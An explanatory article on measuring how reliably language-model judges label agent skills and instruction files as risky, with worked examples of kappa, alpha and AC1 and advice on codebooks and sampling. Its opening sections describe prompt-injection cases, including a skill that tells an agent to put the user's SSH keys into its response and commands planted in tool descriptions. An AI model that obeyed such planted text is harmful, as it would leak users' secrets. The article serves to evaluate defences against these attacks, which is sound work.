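# How reliably language models judge security risk in agent instructions

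## What the judge reads and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and send data over a network. Agent instructions are the texts, written mostly in prose, that an agent should follow while it works. Some come from the user's own team and others from strangers who publish them on a public registry. Registries increasingly use a judge to decide which instructions are risky. A judge is a language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings that assigns a label to a text. How far to trust that label depends on what the judge was meant to detect and how it was tested.

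### Text that an agent acts on

A skill is a shareable package of instructions for a particular kind of task. The Agent Skills *Specification*, the official definition of the format, defines a skill as a directory that contains at least a file named SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic explains that at startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's request. The agent opens the rest of a skill when a task seems to call for it.

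A repository instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, gives coding agents a software project's build commands, conventions and rules at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that they grow like configuration code, through frequent small additions. A verdict on such a file can therefore go out of date quickly.

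A tool description is a short text that tells an agent what an external tool does. Many descriptions reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawHub Security Signals* that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions. Attackers have exploited this by planting commands in them.

Plain text is a security risk here because the agent carries it out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys, the files that unlock remote servers, and include them in its response. The skill contains no suspicious code, but the keys leak through the conversation. When Liu and colleagues ran three established code scanners on 100 skills, none detected any prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates an agent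 into bypassing its controls or taking unintended actions. Of the 31,132 skills in their main dataset, 88.5% contained no scripts. A tool that inspects only code has little to inspect in most skills, which is the main reason for using a language model.

Prose is also a weak form of protection. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the built-in controls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A "deny" setting blocks an action before the agent can take it, whereas the model has to interpret a "do not" in the file. Only about 4–16% of the security rules that Yan's method retrieved had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. A judge should therefore give limited credit to a reassuring line such as "never share the user's password". The line is evidence of what the author wants readers to believe, and perhaps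 of what the agent will attempt, but it can't stop the agent from sharing the password.

### Four meanings of "risky"

Take a short skill, constructed for illustration:

```
name: meeting-notes-sync
description: Copies your meeting notes to a local folder,
  using the login session of your notes app.

1. Read the session token that the notes app keeps on this computer.
2. Use it to download every note changed since yesterday.
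3. Save each note as a file in ~/notes.
```

A session token is a string that proves to an online service that the user has already logged in. Whoever holds it can usually act as that user until it expires.

If the judge's task is to find malicious intent, the skill is harmless, since nothing suggests that its author meant harm and the notes go to the user's own disk. But a careless design can create an exploitable weakness without any malice from the author, if a third party can turn it against the user. Other people at the meeting may have written parts of the notes, and an agent that later reads the folder could mistake a sentence in them for an instruction, so a strict reviewer might well object.

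Excessive authority means more power than the job requires. Copying notes requires only permission to read them, but a session token probably also lets its holder edit and delete them, so the skill looks risky on this count. Poor disclosure means that a skill does something its description wouldn't lead a user to expect. The description here mentions the login session, so the skill passes. If that mention were removed, the skill would fail, even though the agent would still carry out the same three steps.

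The example has a real counterpart on ClawHub, the public skill registry of the open-source agent project OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that syncs meeting notes to local files with the user's existing desktop session token. The registry judged the skill clean. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that checks skills for risky authority and behaviour, gave it a score of 100, against an average of 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the score reflects the power that the user accepts and the registry found no wrongdoing. That reading is sensible, but it works only for someone who knows that the score and the verdict measure different things.

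In other skills from the same collection, the meanings differ in other ways. A Roku television controller, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was genuine and did what its purpose required. It also contained ways to issue commands through the messaging service Telegram that its description did not properly disclose, and the registry marked it suspicious. A browser-automation skill openly advertised that it could get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It was still judged malicious, on the grounds that a registry may refuse to distribute a tool built for abuse even if the person installing it is not the victim.

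The category name of a finding also doesn't show whether a skill is harmful. SkillSpector reported "data exfiltration", the movement of data to an outside party, in 1,196 clean skills (roughly 3%) and 996 suspicious ones (roughly 4%). An email summariser also moves data out when it does its job of delivering summaries to a channel the user has chosen.

Studies that merge the meanings produce numbers that are easy to misread. Liu and colleagues found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of skills, but they used the word for deliberate malice, negligent code and merely dangerous patterns because their method could not reliably distinguish them. They even counted a software dependency without a fixed version number. They found high-severity patterns, which they say strongly suggest malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now publicly separates two of the questions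 by giving each release a risk level, which describes how much power it has, and an audit status, which advises the user what to do. The status depends mainly on whether the power is expected, disclosed and proportionate.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Liu and colleagues published their judge's full prompt. It gives the model the role of a security analyst and lists 14 patterns in four categories: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation (gaining more access than the stated purpose needs) and supply chain risks. A program then adds the skill's metadata, instructions and scripts to the prompt. For each category, the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 and supporting evidence in a machine-readable format. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, with the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, set to zero.

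The judge saw only skills that an earlier automated check had flagged, and fixed rules turned its answers into a result. A skill counted as vulnerable if the judge confirmed the finding with a confidence of at least 0.6. The judge needed a confidence of 0.8 to overturn a finding by the rule-based scanner. Liu and colleagues chose the uneven thresholds because they preferred false alarms to missed attacks, but another team could defend a different choice. The confidence is also model output, so a stated 0.8 means that the judge is right four times in five only if somebody has checked its past verdicts and found that rate.

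The production judge at ClawHub has more to read. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) places a copy of the skill, its metadata and the findings of other scanners in a temporary workspace. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, examines them under a fixed prompt and writes a verdict. According to OpenClaw, the evaluation also weighs the skill's origin and moderation history. Changing the model, prompt, settings or evidence creates a different judge, and test results for the old one do not automatically apply to it.

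The usual verdicts are clean, suspicious and malicious. OpenClaw defines clean as having no blocking issue, suspicious as needing caution or review, and malicious as unsafe. The suspicious label covers a wide range of problems. In ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a verdict page from March, the judge found that a skill's behaviour matched its stated purpose but still rated it suspicious with medium confidence. The judge's reasons included silent scheduled scans and saved files that the skill had not declared. These are mostly failures to disclose, but a user who sees only "suspicious" cannot tell them from signs of theft.

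When OpenClaw introduced scans by VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, it automatically approved skills labelled benign, attached a warning to those labelled suspicious and instantly blocked downloads of those labelled malicious. This is an example of gating, which means using a verdict to decide, without human review, whether people can publish, install or run an instruction. ClawHub's public audit pages have since switched to the statuses Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious.

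### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Social scientists who do content analysis faced a similar problem long before language models. They sort texts or images into categories under written rules. The person or model that assigns the labels is called a coder, and the definitions, decision rules and examples make up the codebook. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) use the example of five coders who rate newspaper articles by how likely a political challenger seems to win. They argue that before anyone draws conclusions from such ratings, the researcher has to find out whether the ratings reflect the articles or only the coders' quirks. A judge's prompt is also a codebook, often a very short one, and the judge's labels may likewise reflect its own quirks rather than the text it reads.

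Content analysts distinguish three kinds of reliability, which Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks by the strength of the evidence they give. The weakest is stability, a coder's agreement with itself when it labels the same items again. This is easy to test in a judge by submitting the same skills several times and counting the verdicts that change. Liu and colleagues ran their judge three times and got identical verdicts for 94.5% of skills. Their appendix reports changes in 11 of 200 skills, although their main text describes a rerun of every candidate. The result rules out a judge that guesses at random, but it doesn't show whether another competent reader would agree with the verdicts.

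Reproducibility, the next in strength, is agreement between different coders who independently use the same codebook. One tests a judge this way by giving its written definitions to other models or to people and comparing the labels. For Liu and colleagues, two security researchers separately labelled 200 skills and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 on whether a skill was vulnerable, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that trained people can apply that codebook consistently, at least when deciding whether a skill is vulnerable.

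Independence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Krippendorff requires coders to work only from identical written instructions and not to discuss the task, because shared hints raise agreement without making the codebook clearer. ClawHub's judge reads SkillSpector's findings before it rules, so agreement between the two is little evidence of reproducibility. Koc and colleagues also warn that SkillSpector relies partly on a language model, and two such systems may agree because they work alike.

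Judges tend to do better on stability than on reproducibility. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a study in which language models sorted texts into categories, measured both with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect. A model's average agreement with itself over three runs ranged from .782 to .909 under a shared codebook, while agreement between models ranged from .661 to .724. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) found the same ordering with five models. Neither study concerned security, so the size of the gap may differ for skills, but both suggest that consistent results from one judge's repeat runs do not show that other judges would agree.

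Accuracy, the strongest kind of reliability, is agreement with a reference standard, the labels that a test treats as correct. Liu and colleagues' full system found 82.5% of the skills that the final human labels marked as vulnerable in their set of 200, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable by those labels. These figures describe the scanners and the judge together.

### Consistent and still wrong

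If a judge treats every skill that reads a session token as attempted theft, it will call the note-syncing skill malicious every time, which is perfect stability. A second model with the same habit will agree, so reproducibility will look excellent too. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness with two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken. Artstein (2012) compares the problem to a mercury thermometer that is consistent but miscalibrated.

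In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a study from another field, a model inferred fans' ratings of an experience from their written comments. The model gave exactly the same rating in 87% of repeat comparisons, yet its ratings differed systematically from the fans' own, and further runs would only have reproduced the difference. The paper also finds this consistency exceptional compared with typical agreement between human coders. However, the model's agreement with itself measures stability, while agreement between coders measures reproducibility, which is a harder test to pass.

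The consistent but mistaken judge lacks validity, meaning that its labels do not capture what their user wants to know. Validity requires reliability, as Artstein and Poesio explain, since coders who contradict one another cannot all be right, but reliability does not guarantee validity. Even a highly accurate judge can lack validity for a user's purpose. The researchers who labelled skills for Liu and colleagues worked from the same 14 patterns that appear in the judge's prompt, including unfixed dependencies, so the accuracy figures show how well the system finds those patterns. A registry that wants to know which authors are malicious would need a reference standard built around that question.

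Such standards take a lot of work to produce. Each of the 200 skills took 15 to 30 minutes of an expert's time, and a third researcher helped to settle disagreements. Krippendorff notes that trusted standards are rare, and that a standard covering all the material would leave nothing to code, so in practice they cover small samples. A reference standard can also come from watching what a skill does. Liu and colleagues ran 25 of their most confidently flagged skills in isolated containers and saw malicious behaviour in 18. Four were inconclusive, and three were legitimate security tools.

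Large collections usually use silver labels, which are assigned by a machine. Koc and colleagues released silver labels for ClawHub's skills, 99.6% of them produced by GPT-5.5. These verdicts are useful for studying how scanners differ, but Koc and colleagues ask readers not to treat them as ground truth. If a new scanner matched every label, that would show that it agrees with GPT-5.5, but the release does not establish how often GPT-5.5 is wrong about these skills. Koc and colleagues suggest that people label a subset weighted towards disputed cases, and that they record declared purpose, actual behaviour, level of privilege and handling of secrets separately before deriving a single verdict.

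## How agreement beyond chance is calculated

Two coders who label skills at random will agree on some of them. Agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha remove an estimate of this chance agreement. Klein notes in an article on rater agreement that the coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance. The definition matters most when one label is rare, as "malicious" should be on any healthy skill registry.

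### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the fraction of items to which two coders give the same label. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) uses an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. Suppose the items are skills, with 1 meaning risky and 0 meaning harmless.

| Verdict | Skill numbers |
|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 |
| Only Meg flags | 9 |
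| Only Owen flags | 1, 3, 6 |
| Neither flags | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |

Meg and Owen both flag skill 2 and both pass five others, so their raw agreement (Ao) is 6/10, or 0.60.

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach if each kept their own flag rate but scattered the flags at random. Meg flags 20% of the skills and Owen 40%. By chance they would both flag a skill 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time and both pass it 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The expected agreement (Ae) is the sum, 0.56. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders cover:

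```
kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)
      = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56)
      = 0.09
```

Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why raw agreement cannot be compared between studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of labels. Coders who choose evenly at random agree on half the items when there are two labels but only a third when there are three. A study that merges "suspicious" and "malicious" therefore tends to report higher agreement than one that keeps them separate, even if its coders judge the items no better. Second, chance agreement is higher when some labels are much more common than others. If 95% of items carry one of two labels, coders who guess in those proportions agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

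### Fleiss' kappa for several coders

Cohen's kappa works for one pair of coders. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number by counting pairs within each item. If two of three judges call a skill risky and the third calls it harmless, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the skill scores 0.33. In general, for an item with c coders, of whom n_k choose label k:

```
agreement on the item = sum over k of n_k(n_k − 1) / (c(c − 1))
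Ao = average of this value over all items
Ae = sum over k of (p_k)²
Fleiss' kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)
```

Here p_k is the share of the coders' combined labels that are k. Meg and Owen used "risky" for 6 of their 20 labels, so p is 0.3 for risky and 0.7 for harmless. Expected agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and the coefficient is 0.05.

The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading because, as Artstein and Poesio explain, Fleiss generalised Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the coders' label rates, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each coder's rates separate. Another extension to several coders keeps the rates separate, so a paper that reports "kappa" for five judges should state which formula it used.

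### Krippendorff's alpha and the coincidence table

Alpha starts from disagreement:

```
alpha = 1 − Do / De
```

Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Both come from a coincidence table, which counts labels instead of items. Each skill enters the table twice, once as the pair Meg–Owen and once as Owen–Meg. Skill 1, which Meg passed and Owen flagged, adds one to the harmless–risky cell and one to the risky–harmless cell. Skill 2 adds two to the risky–risky cell. The ten skills produce this table:

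| | Harmless | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Risky | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Eight of the 20 entries are mismatches, so Do is 0.40. De is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without putting the first one back, differ. That chance is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095.

Fleiss' kappa gave 0.05 for the same labels. The values differ because Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement as if the first label were put back before the second is drawn. This matters with 20 labels but hardly at all with 2,000.

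Alpha can still be calculated when coders leave some items unlabelled. A skill with m labels contributes every pair of them, each weighted by 1/(m − 1), so that each label counts once in total. A skill with a single label drops out because that label has no other to be compared with. Krippendorff gives a larger example in which four observers label twelve items and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, so dropping it leaves 40 usable labels, and alpha is 0.743.

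This is convenient for judges, which sometimes time out or return an answer that a program cannot parse, but the researcher has to record these failures as missing. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, the study of models as coders described earlier, the program treated a text that the model had skipped as one to which no code applied. The paper acknowledges that this can confuse a coding decision with an output failure. In a security test, the same shortcut would record a skill as safe when the judge had crashed. Alpha also does not correct for labels that are missing for a reason. If a judge tends to fail on the most alarming skills, the coefficient mostly describes agreement on the less alarming ones.

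### Distances between labels

With the labels clean, suspicious and malicious, a researcher may want to treat confusing clean with malicious as worse than confusing two neighbouring labels. Alpha allows this through a distance function, which weights each kind of mismatch in both Do and De. The nominal distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for any others. The interval distance is the squared difference between numerical scores. The ordinal distance depends on how often the coders used each rank. For two different ranks, the number of labels that fall between them is added to half the number at each of the two ranks, and the sum is squared.

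The choice of distance can change alpha considerably, so a reported alpha means little unless the report also names the distance. For Krippendorff's twelve items, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff got an ordinal alpha of 0.76 but a nominal alpha of 0.48 for their newspaper ratings, where most disagreements were only one rank apart.

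Ordinal distance can also give little weight to disagreements that matter for security. Suppose that a set of labels contains 80 clean, 15 suspicious and 5 malicious. The distance between clean and suspicious is (40 + 7.5)², or about 2,256, while the distance between suspicious and malicious is (7.5 + 2.5)², or 100. The second distance is much smaller because few labels are suspicious or malicious. Yet when OpenClaw first scanned ClawHub's skills, a suspicious verdict led to a warning and a malicious one blocked the download. A registry could instead choose weights that reflect how serious each confusion would be, provided that it fixes them before seeing the results.

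Some scanners return a set of findings for each skill. *Who Writes the Codebook?* uses the MASI distance to compare sets. MASI starts with the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels across both sets. It multiplies this by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only partly overlap and 0 if they share nothing, then subtracts the product from 1. If one judge reports prompt injection and data exfiltration and another reports only data exfiltration, the similarity is 1/2, the product is 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. Two empty sets have a distance of 0. Artstein and Poesio warn that several distances for sets are reasonable and that each gives a different alpha for the same labels.

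This flexibility explains much of alpha's popularity. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on evaluating AI, compares four coefficients, of which only alpha accepts any number of raters, any measure of distance between labels, and missing labels. Haman (2026) notes in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that alpha is still recommended in content analysis.

### When one coder flags more than another

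Alpha and Cohen's kappa also differ in how they treat one judge being stricter than the other. Suppose two judges read 1,000 skills. They both flag 100, both leave 700 unflagged, and disagree about the other 200. If each judge flags 100 of the disputed skills, alpha and kappa are both about 0.38.

If one strict judge instead flags all 200 disputed skills, it flags 300 in total and the lenient judge flags only 100. Alpha stays at 0.38 because the pool still contains 400 flags and the number of mismatches has not changed. The consistent difference in strictness raises kappa to 0.41, because kappa calculates expected agreement from the judges' separate rates of 30% and 10%. This lowers expected agreement from 0.68 to 0.66, while raw agreement stays at 80%.

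Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious fault, because systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliability and should not improve a reliability coefficient. Artstein and Poesio find it less paradoxical. In their view, alpha estimates chance agreement between arbitrary coders, kappa estimates it for the particular coders in the study, and researchers should choose the coefficient that estimates what they want to know. They also cite an earlier finding that the same data can fall above the 0.67 threshold with one coefficient and below it with the other.

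Alpha's treatment of differing flag rates seems to suit a registry better, because a judge that flags 300 skills where another flags 100 creates 200 extra warnings or blocks that affect publishers. But the gap between the coefficients is often small, so a report should also state each judge's flag rate.

### What rare labels do to the coefficients

The next table shows two pairs of coders, each labelling 1,000 skills. Both pairs disagree on exactly 20.

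| | Risky skills rare | Risky skills common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first coder flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second coder flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Expected agreement for kappa | 96.08% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 |

When risky skills are rare, each coder flags 2% of the skills, and the coders would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, of them by chance alone. That leaves 3.92 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance, of which the coders achieve 1.92. When risky skills are common, chance accounts for only half of the agreement, so the same 20 disagreements have little effect on the share achieved.

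Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same effect in real data. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each task. The three, all doctoral students, and 13 language models labelled the texts independently using the same codebooks. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders' raw agreement on these tasks was above 85%, but their alpha was below 0.45. On one of the four, about portrayals of Western dysfunction, they agreed on 88.7% of pairs and had an alpha of 0.39. On a fiscal policy task, their agreement was similar, at 88.0%, but their alpha was 0.73.

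Low alphas had other causes besides prevalence. The coders had no training and did not discuss cases, which Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge may have reduced agreement. Raw agreement was only 64% on a task about an adversary's domestic politics. When the researchers wrote a clearer codebook for that task and labelled the same texts again, human alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

A low alpha can still be a useful benchmark if everyone labels the same items. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, humans averaged an alpha of 0.61 with one another, and every model except the old Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive humans are "observationally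 equivalent" as coders. That is fair for these tasks, though the models were not compared with a trained team. Equal agreement also does not show that either group's labels are correct.

### AC1 and the dispute over rare labels

Some statisticians think that kappa and alpha are unfair to coders when labels are very uneven. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two labels, with p as the average flag rate of the coders:

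```
Ae = 2p(1 − p)
AC1 = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)
```

When risky skills are rare, p is 0.02 and Ae is 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or 0.98. When risky skills are common, AC1 is 0.96, the same as kappa. The pair with rare risky skills therefore has the higher AC1, although its kappa was only 0.49.

The case for AC1 is that kappa models chance unrealistically. Kappa reaches an expected agreement of 96% by treating every label as if it were assigned at random, but a competent reader who passes a skill for formatting dates is not guessing. Gwet's model assumes that coders guess only on some items. It estimates the share of those items as 4p(1 − p), which is largest when the labels split evenly and close to zero when nearly all of them are the same. Two random guesses between two labels match half the time, so the expected chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). *Can Large Language Models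 Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal to prefer AC1 for imbalanced categories because kappa can be misleadingly low there.

AC1 can be high because coders agree on the common label, even when they fail to recognise the rare one. Hayes and Krippendorff make this objection to S, an older coefficient that treats all labels as equally likely, because rarely used categories inflate it. The objection also applies to AC1. Suppose two coders each flag 20 of the 1,000 skills as risky, with no skill flagged by both. Raw agreement is 96%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.96, which is the same AC1 as for the pair who agreed on 490 risky skills and disagreed on 20.

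The objection to AC1 is more persuasive when coders are judging security risk, because the people running a registry already know that most skills are harmless and need to know whether coders can pick out the others. But defenders of AC1 are right that a kappa of 0.49 does not prove careless work. It is better to publish the four counts and calculate agreement separately for each label, because no single coefficient can show where the coders differ. In the table with rare risky skills, when one coder flags a skill, the other also flags it 10 times out of 20, or 50%. When one coder passes a skill, the other agrees 970 times out of 980, or 99%.

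### Samples with extra positives

Researchers often deal with a rare label by building a sample in which it is common. Cha and Kim (2026) did this in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, a study of Moltbook, a social platform on which most users are AI agents. They looked for posts that make a strong claim about AI agents as a group, for example about their rights. Such claims appeared in 5.7% of the posts they studied. After Qwen3.5-397B had coded 1,706 posts, they gave Claude Sonnet 100 of them, half of which Qwen had labeled as making a strong claim. On the 97 posts with labels from both models, raw agreement was 68% and kappa was 0.37.

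Cha and Kim state that these kappas are not estimates for the whole population of posts, because expected agreement depends on prevalence. Suppose a second coder agrees with 90% of a first coder's positives and 90% of the negatives. Kappa is 0.80 in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 0.46 at a prevalence of 5.7%.

The correction can also raise kappa. On Moltbook, Sonnet confirmed 19 of Qwen's 50 positives and flagged none of the 47 other posts. If those rates held at a prevalence of 5.7%, raw agreement would be 96% and kappa would be about 0.54, well above the published value. But 47 posts are too few to establish a rate of zero. If Sonnet flagged 6% of the posts that Qwen passed, a sample of 47 would contain no flags about one time in twenty, and kappa for the population would be about 0.27. The enriched sample therefore leaves the population's kappa very uncertain, mainly because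 it contains so few of the ordinary posts that make up 94% of the total.

The formulas do not show that alpha is "less sensitive to prevalence" than kappa, which is Cha and Kim's reason for suggesting it as a further check. Alpha and kappa both fell to 0.49 in the example with rare risky skills. The counts from Moltbook imply an alpha of about 0.31, which is lower than kappa because Qwen flagged far more posts than Sonnet.

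A sample can also be unrepresentative because its items are too easy. Haman tested models on 1,000 invented social media posts, each included only if three advanced models agreed on its label. The best cheap models matched 97–99% of these labels. Haman notes that the results apply to clearly classifiable cases. A test of skills built the same way would leave out the skills on which competent reviewers disagree.

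### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often call an alpha of 0.80 reliable and one of 0.667 tentatively acceptable. Both figures come from Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* first appeared in 1980. The second edition, from 2004, gives 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff did not derive either number from a theorem or an experiment, and argued that the required level should rise with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. An alpha of 0.80 means that the coders disagree one fifth as often as chance would predict, not that 80% of the labels are correct.

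The other common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Their paper was about statistical methods, and they offered these divisions, which they described as "clearly arbitrary", as benchmarks for discussing one worked example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients by how certain they were that each had multiple sclerosis.

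Later writers have applied Landis and Koch's terms far more widely, and sometimes changed them. University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints the original scale next to a later version by Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good" and "almost perfect" becomes "very good". It adds that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A coefficient of 0.63 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's custom. Prevalence alone can move a coefficient from 0.96 to 0.49, so neither scale can show how good the coders are without the label rates. Whether any cut-off could justify automatic blocking depends on the consequences of errors.

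### Intervals and sample size

A coefficient calculated from a sample is an estimate, and researchers usually show its uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. A computer draws items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the original size, then recalculates the coefficient. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff use a variant that draws pairs of labels instead of items. For their 40 newspaper articles, 10,000 rounds gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. Alpha fell below 0.70 in about 1% of rounds and below 0.80 in about 95%, so a researcher could use these data if the required minimum was 0.70, but not if it was 0.80. The more familiar test checks whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant to reliability, because trustworthy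 data have to come close to perfect agreement.

Intervals are much wider when a label is rare. For the two tables of 1,000 skills, a standard approximation puts kappa between about 0.94 and 0.98 when risky skills are common, but between about 0.3 and 0.7 when they are rare. Smaller samples widen the intervals further. If only 100 skills are labeled, in the same proportions as the rare case, both coders flag one skill, each flags one more alone, and neither flags the other 97. Alpha is again 0.49. It rises to 0.80 if one coder changes one label to settle a disagreement, and falls to −0.01 if one coder instead removes their flag from the skill both had flagged. About one bootstrap sample in twenty would contain no flagged skills, which leaves alpha undefined because the expected disagreement is zero.

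The bootstrap can also make results look too certain. *Who Writes the Codebook?* identifies two faults in its own intervals. They treated passages from the same interview as unrelated, and they held expected disagreement fixed although it was also an estimate. A study of skills could easily have both faults. One publisher may release dozens of near-copies, so resampling whole publishers is safer than resampling single skills. When flags are few, expected disagreement depends heavily on how many are in the sample, so it should be recalculated in each round.

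The sample size needed therefore depends on the rarest label that matters. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, cites a calculation from Krippendorff's 2019 textbook. With two coders and four equally common codes, testing for a minimum alpha of 0.800 at the 5% significance level takes 139 codings. The guide adds a rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. That takes 20 skills if each coder flags half of them, but 12,500 if each flags 2%, because both would then flag the same skill by chance only once in 2,500 skills. Liu and colleagues' experts took 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so one coder would need more than 3,000 hours to label 12,500.

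Few projects have the resources for that, so the practical alternative is a stratified sample. A researcher might sort skills with a fast scanner, draw many of those it flags and fewer of those it passes, and then weight each group by its true share of the registry. This keeps the advantage of an enriched sample without treating half of all skills as risky. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the skills that the scanner passed. If a registry has 10,000 of these and coders read 100, each risky skill they find represents 100 in the registry, so this group needs a larger sample than its few risky skills would suggest.

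## What codebook studies show about defining risk

Agreement coefficients can show that coders disagree about risk, but not why. Flawed written definitions are often the cause. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the clearer codebook raised agreement among human coders and also reduced disagreement among the more capable models. Content analysts have a standard procedure for improving a codebook. They choose the unit to label, define the labels and try them on a small pilot sample. Two coders then label a larger sample independently. The analysts add rules for the cases on which the coders disagreed and test the revised codebook on new items.

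### Choosing the unit

The unit is the piece of text that receives a label, such as a whole skill, a sentence or a line of code. Researchers have to settle on the unit before labeling starts. Otherwise, as *Who Writes the Codebook?* points out, a measure of agreement mixes differences in interpretation with differences in how coders divided the text.

The whole skill may seem the natural unit to label, because registries publish and block whole skills. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (2026) uses this unit in a test set that covers six dimensions of risk. A model labels each skill "risk" or "no risk" on every dimension and gives a short reason. Auditors then check the original SKILL.md and accept a positive label only if the file visibly supports it. Without this check, two coders could label a long skill risky because of different lines, and kappa would count this as agreement.

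Smaller units show where the problem is, but they can lose the context that gives a line its meaning. For example, "push without confirmation" removes a human check in a list of steps but imposes one under the heading "Never". Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, divided skills into sentences, bullet points, table cells and code lines. To preserve the context, they showed coders each unit with its section heading and the units just before and after it.

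### Defining the labels and piloting them

A definition has to settle borderline cases as well as obvious ones. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, each entry has a label, a definition, descriptions of what to include and what similar content to exclude, and an example. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an explanation, examples and non-examples, and adds "near-hits" and "near-misses" for cases close to the boundary.

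A rule can be easy to apply consistently and still be a bad definition. Nakamura and colleagues note that anyone can replicate a keyword count, but that it usually fails to capture the concept. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) reports that, on a sample of 120 skills, risk levels based on keywords matched a stronger model's for only 34.2%. The keyword method overreported high risk because harmless words such as "token" triggered its security patterns. A cheaper language model matched the stronger one exactly on 71.7% of the skills and came within one level, on a four-level scale, on 95.8%. The stronger model's labels are silver labels, so these figures do not show which method was correct, but the keyword method's mistake with words like "token" is easy to recognise.

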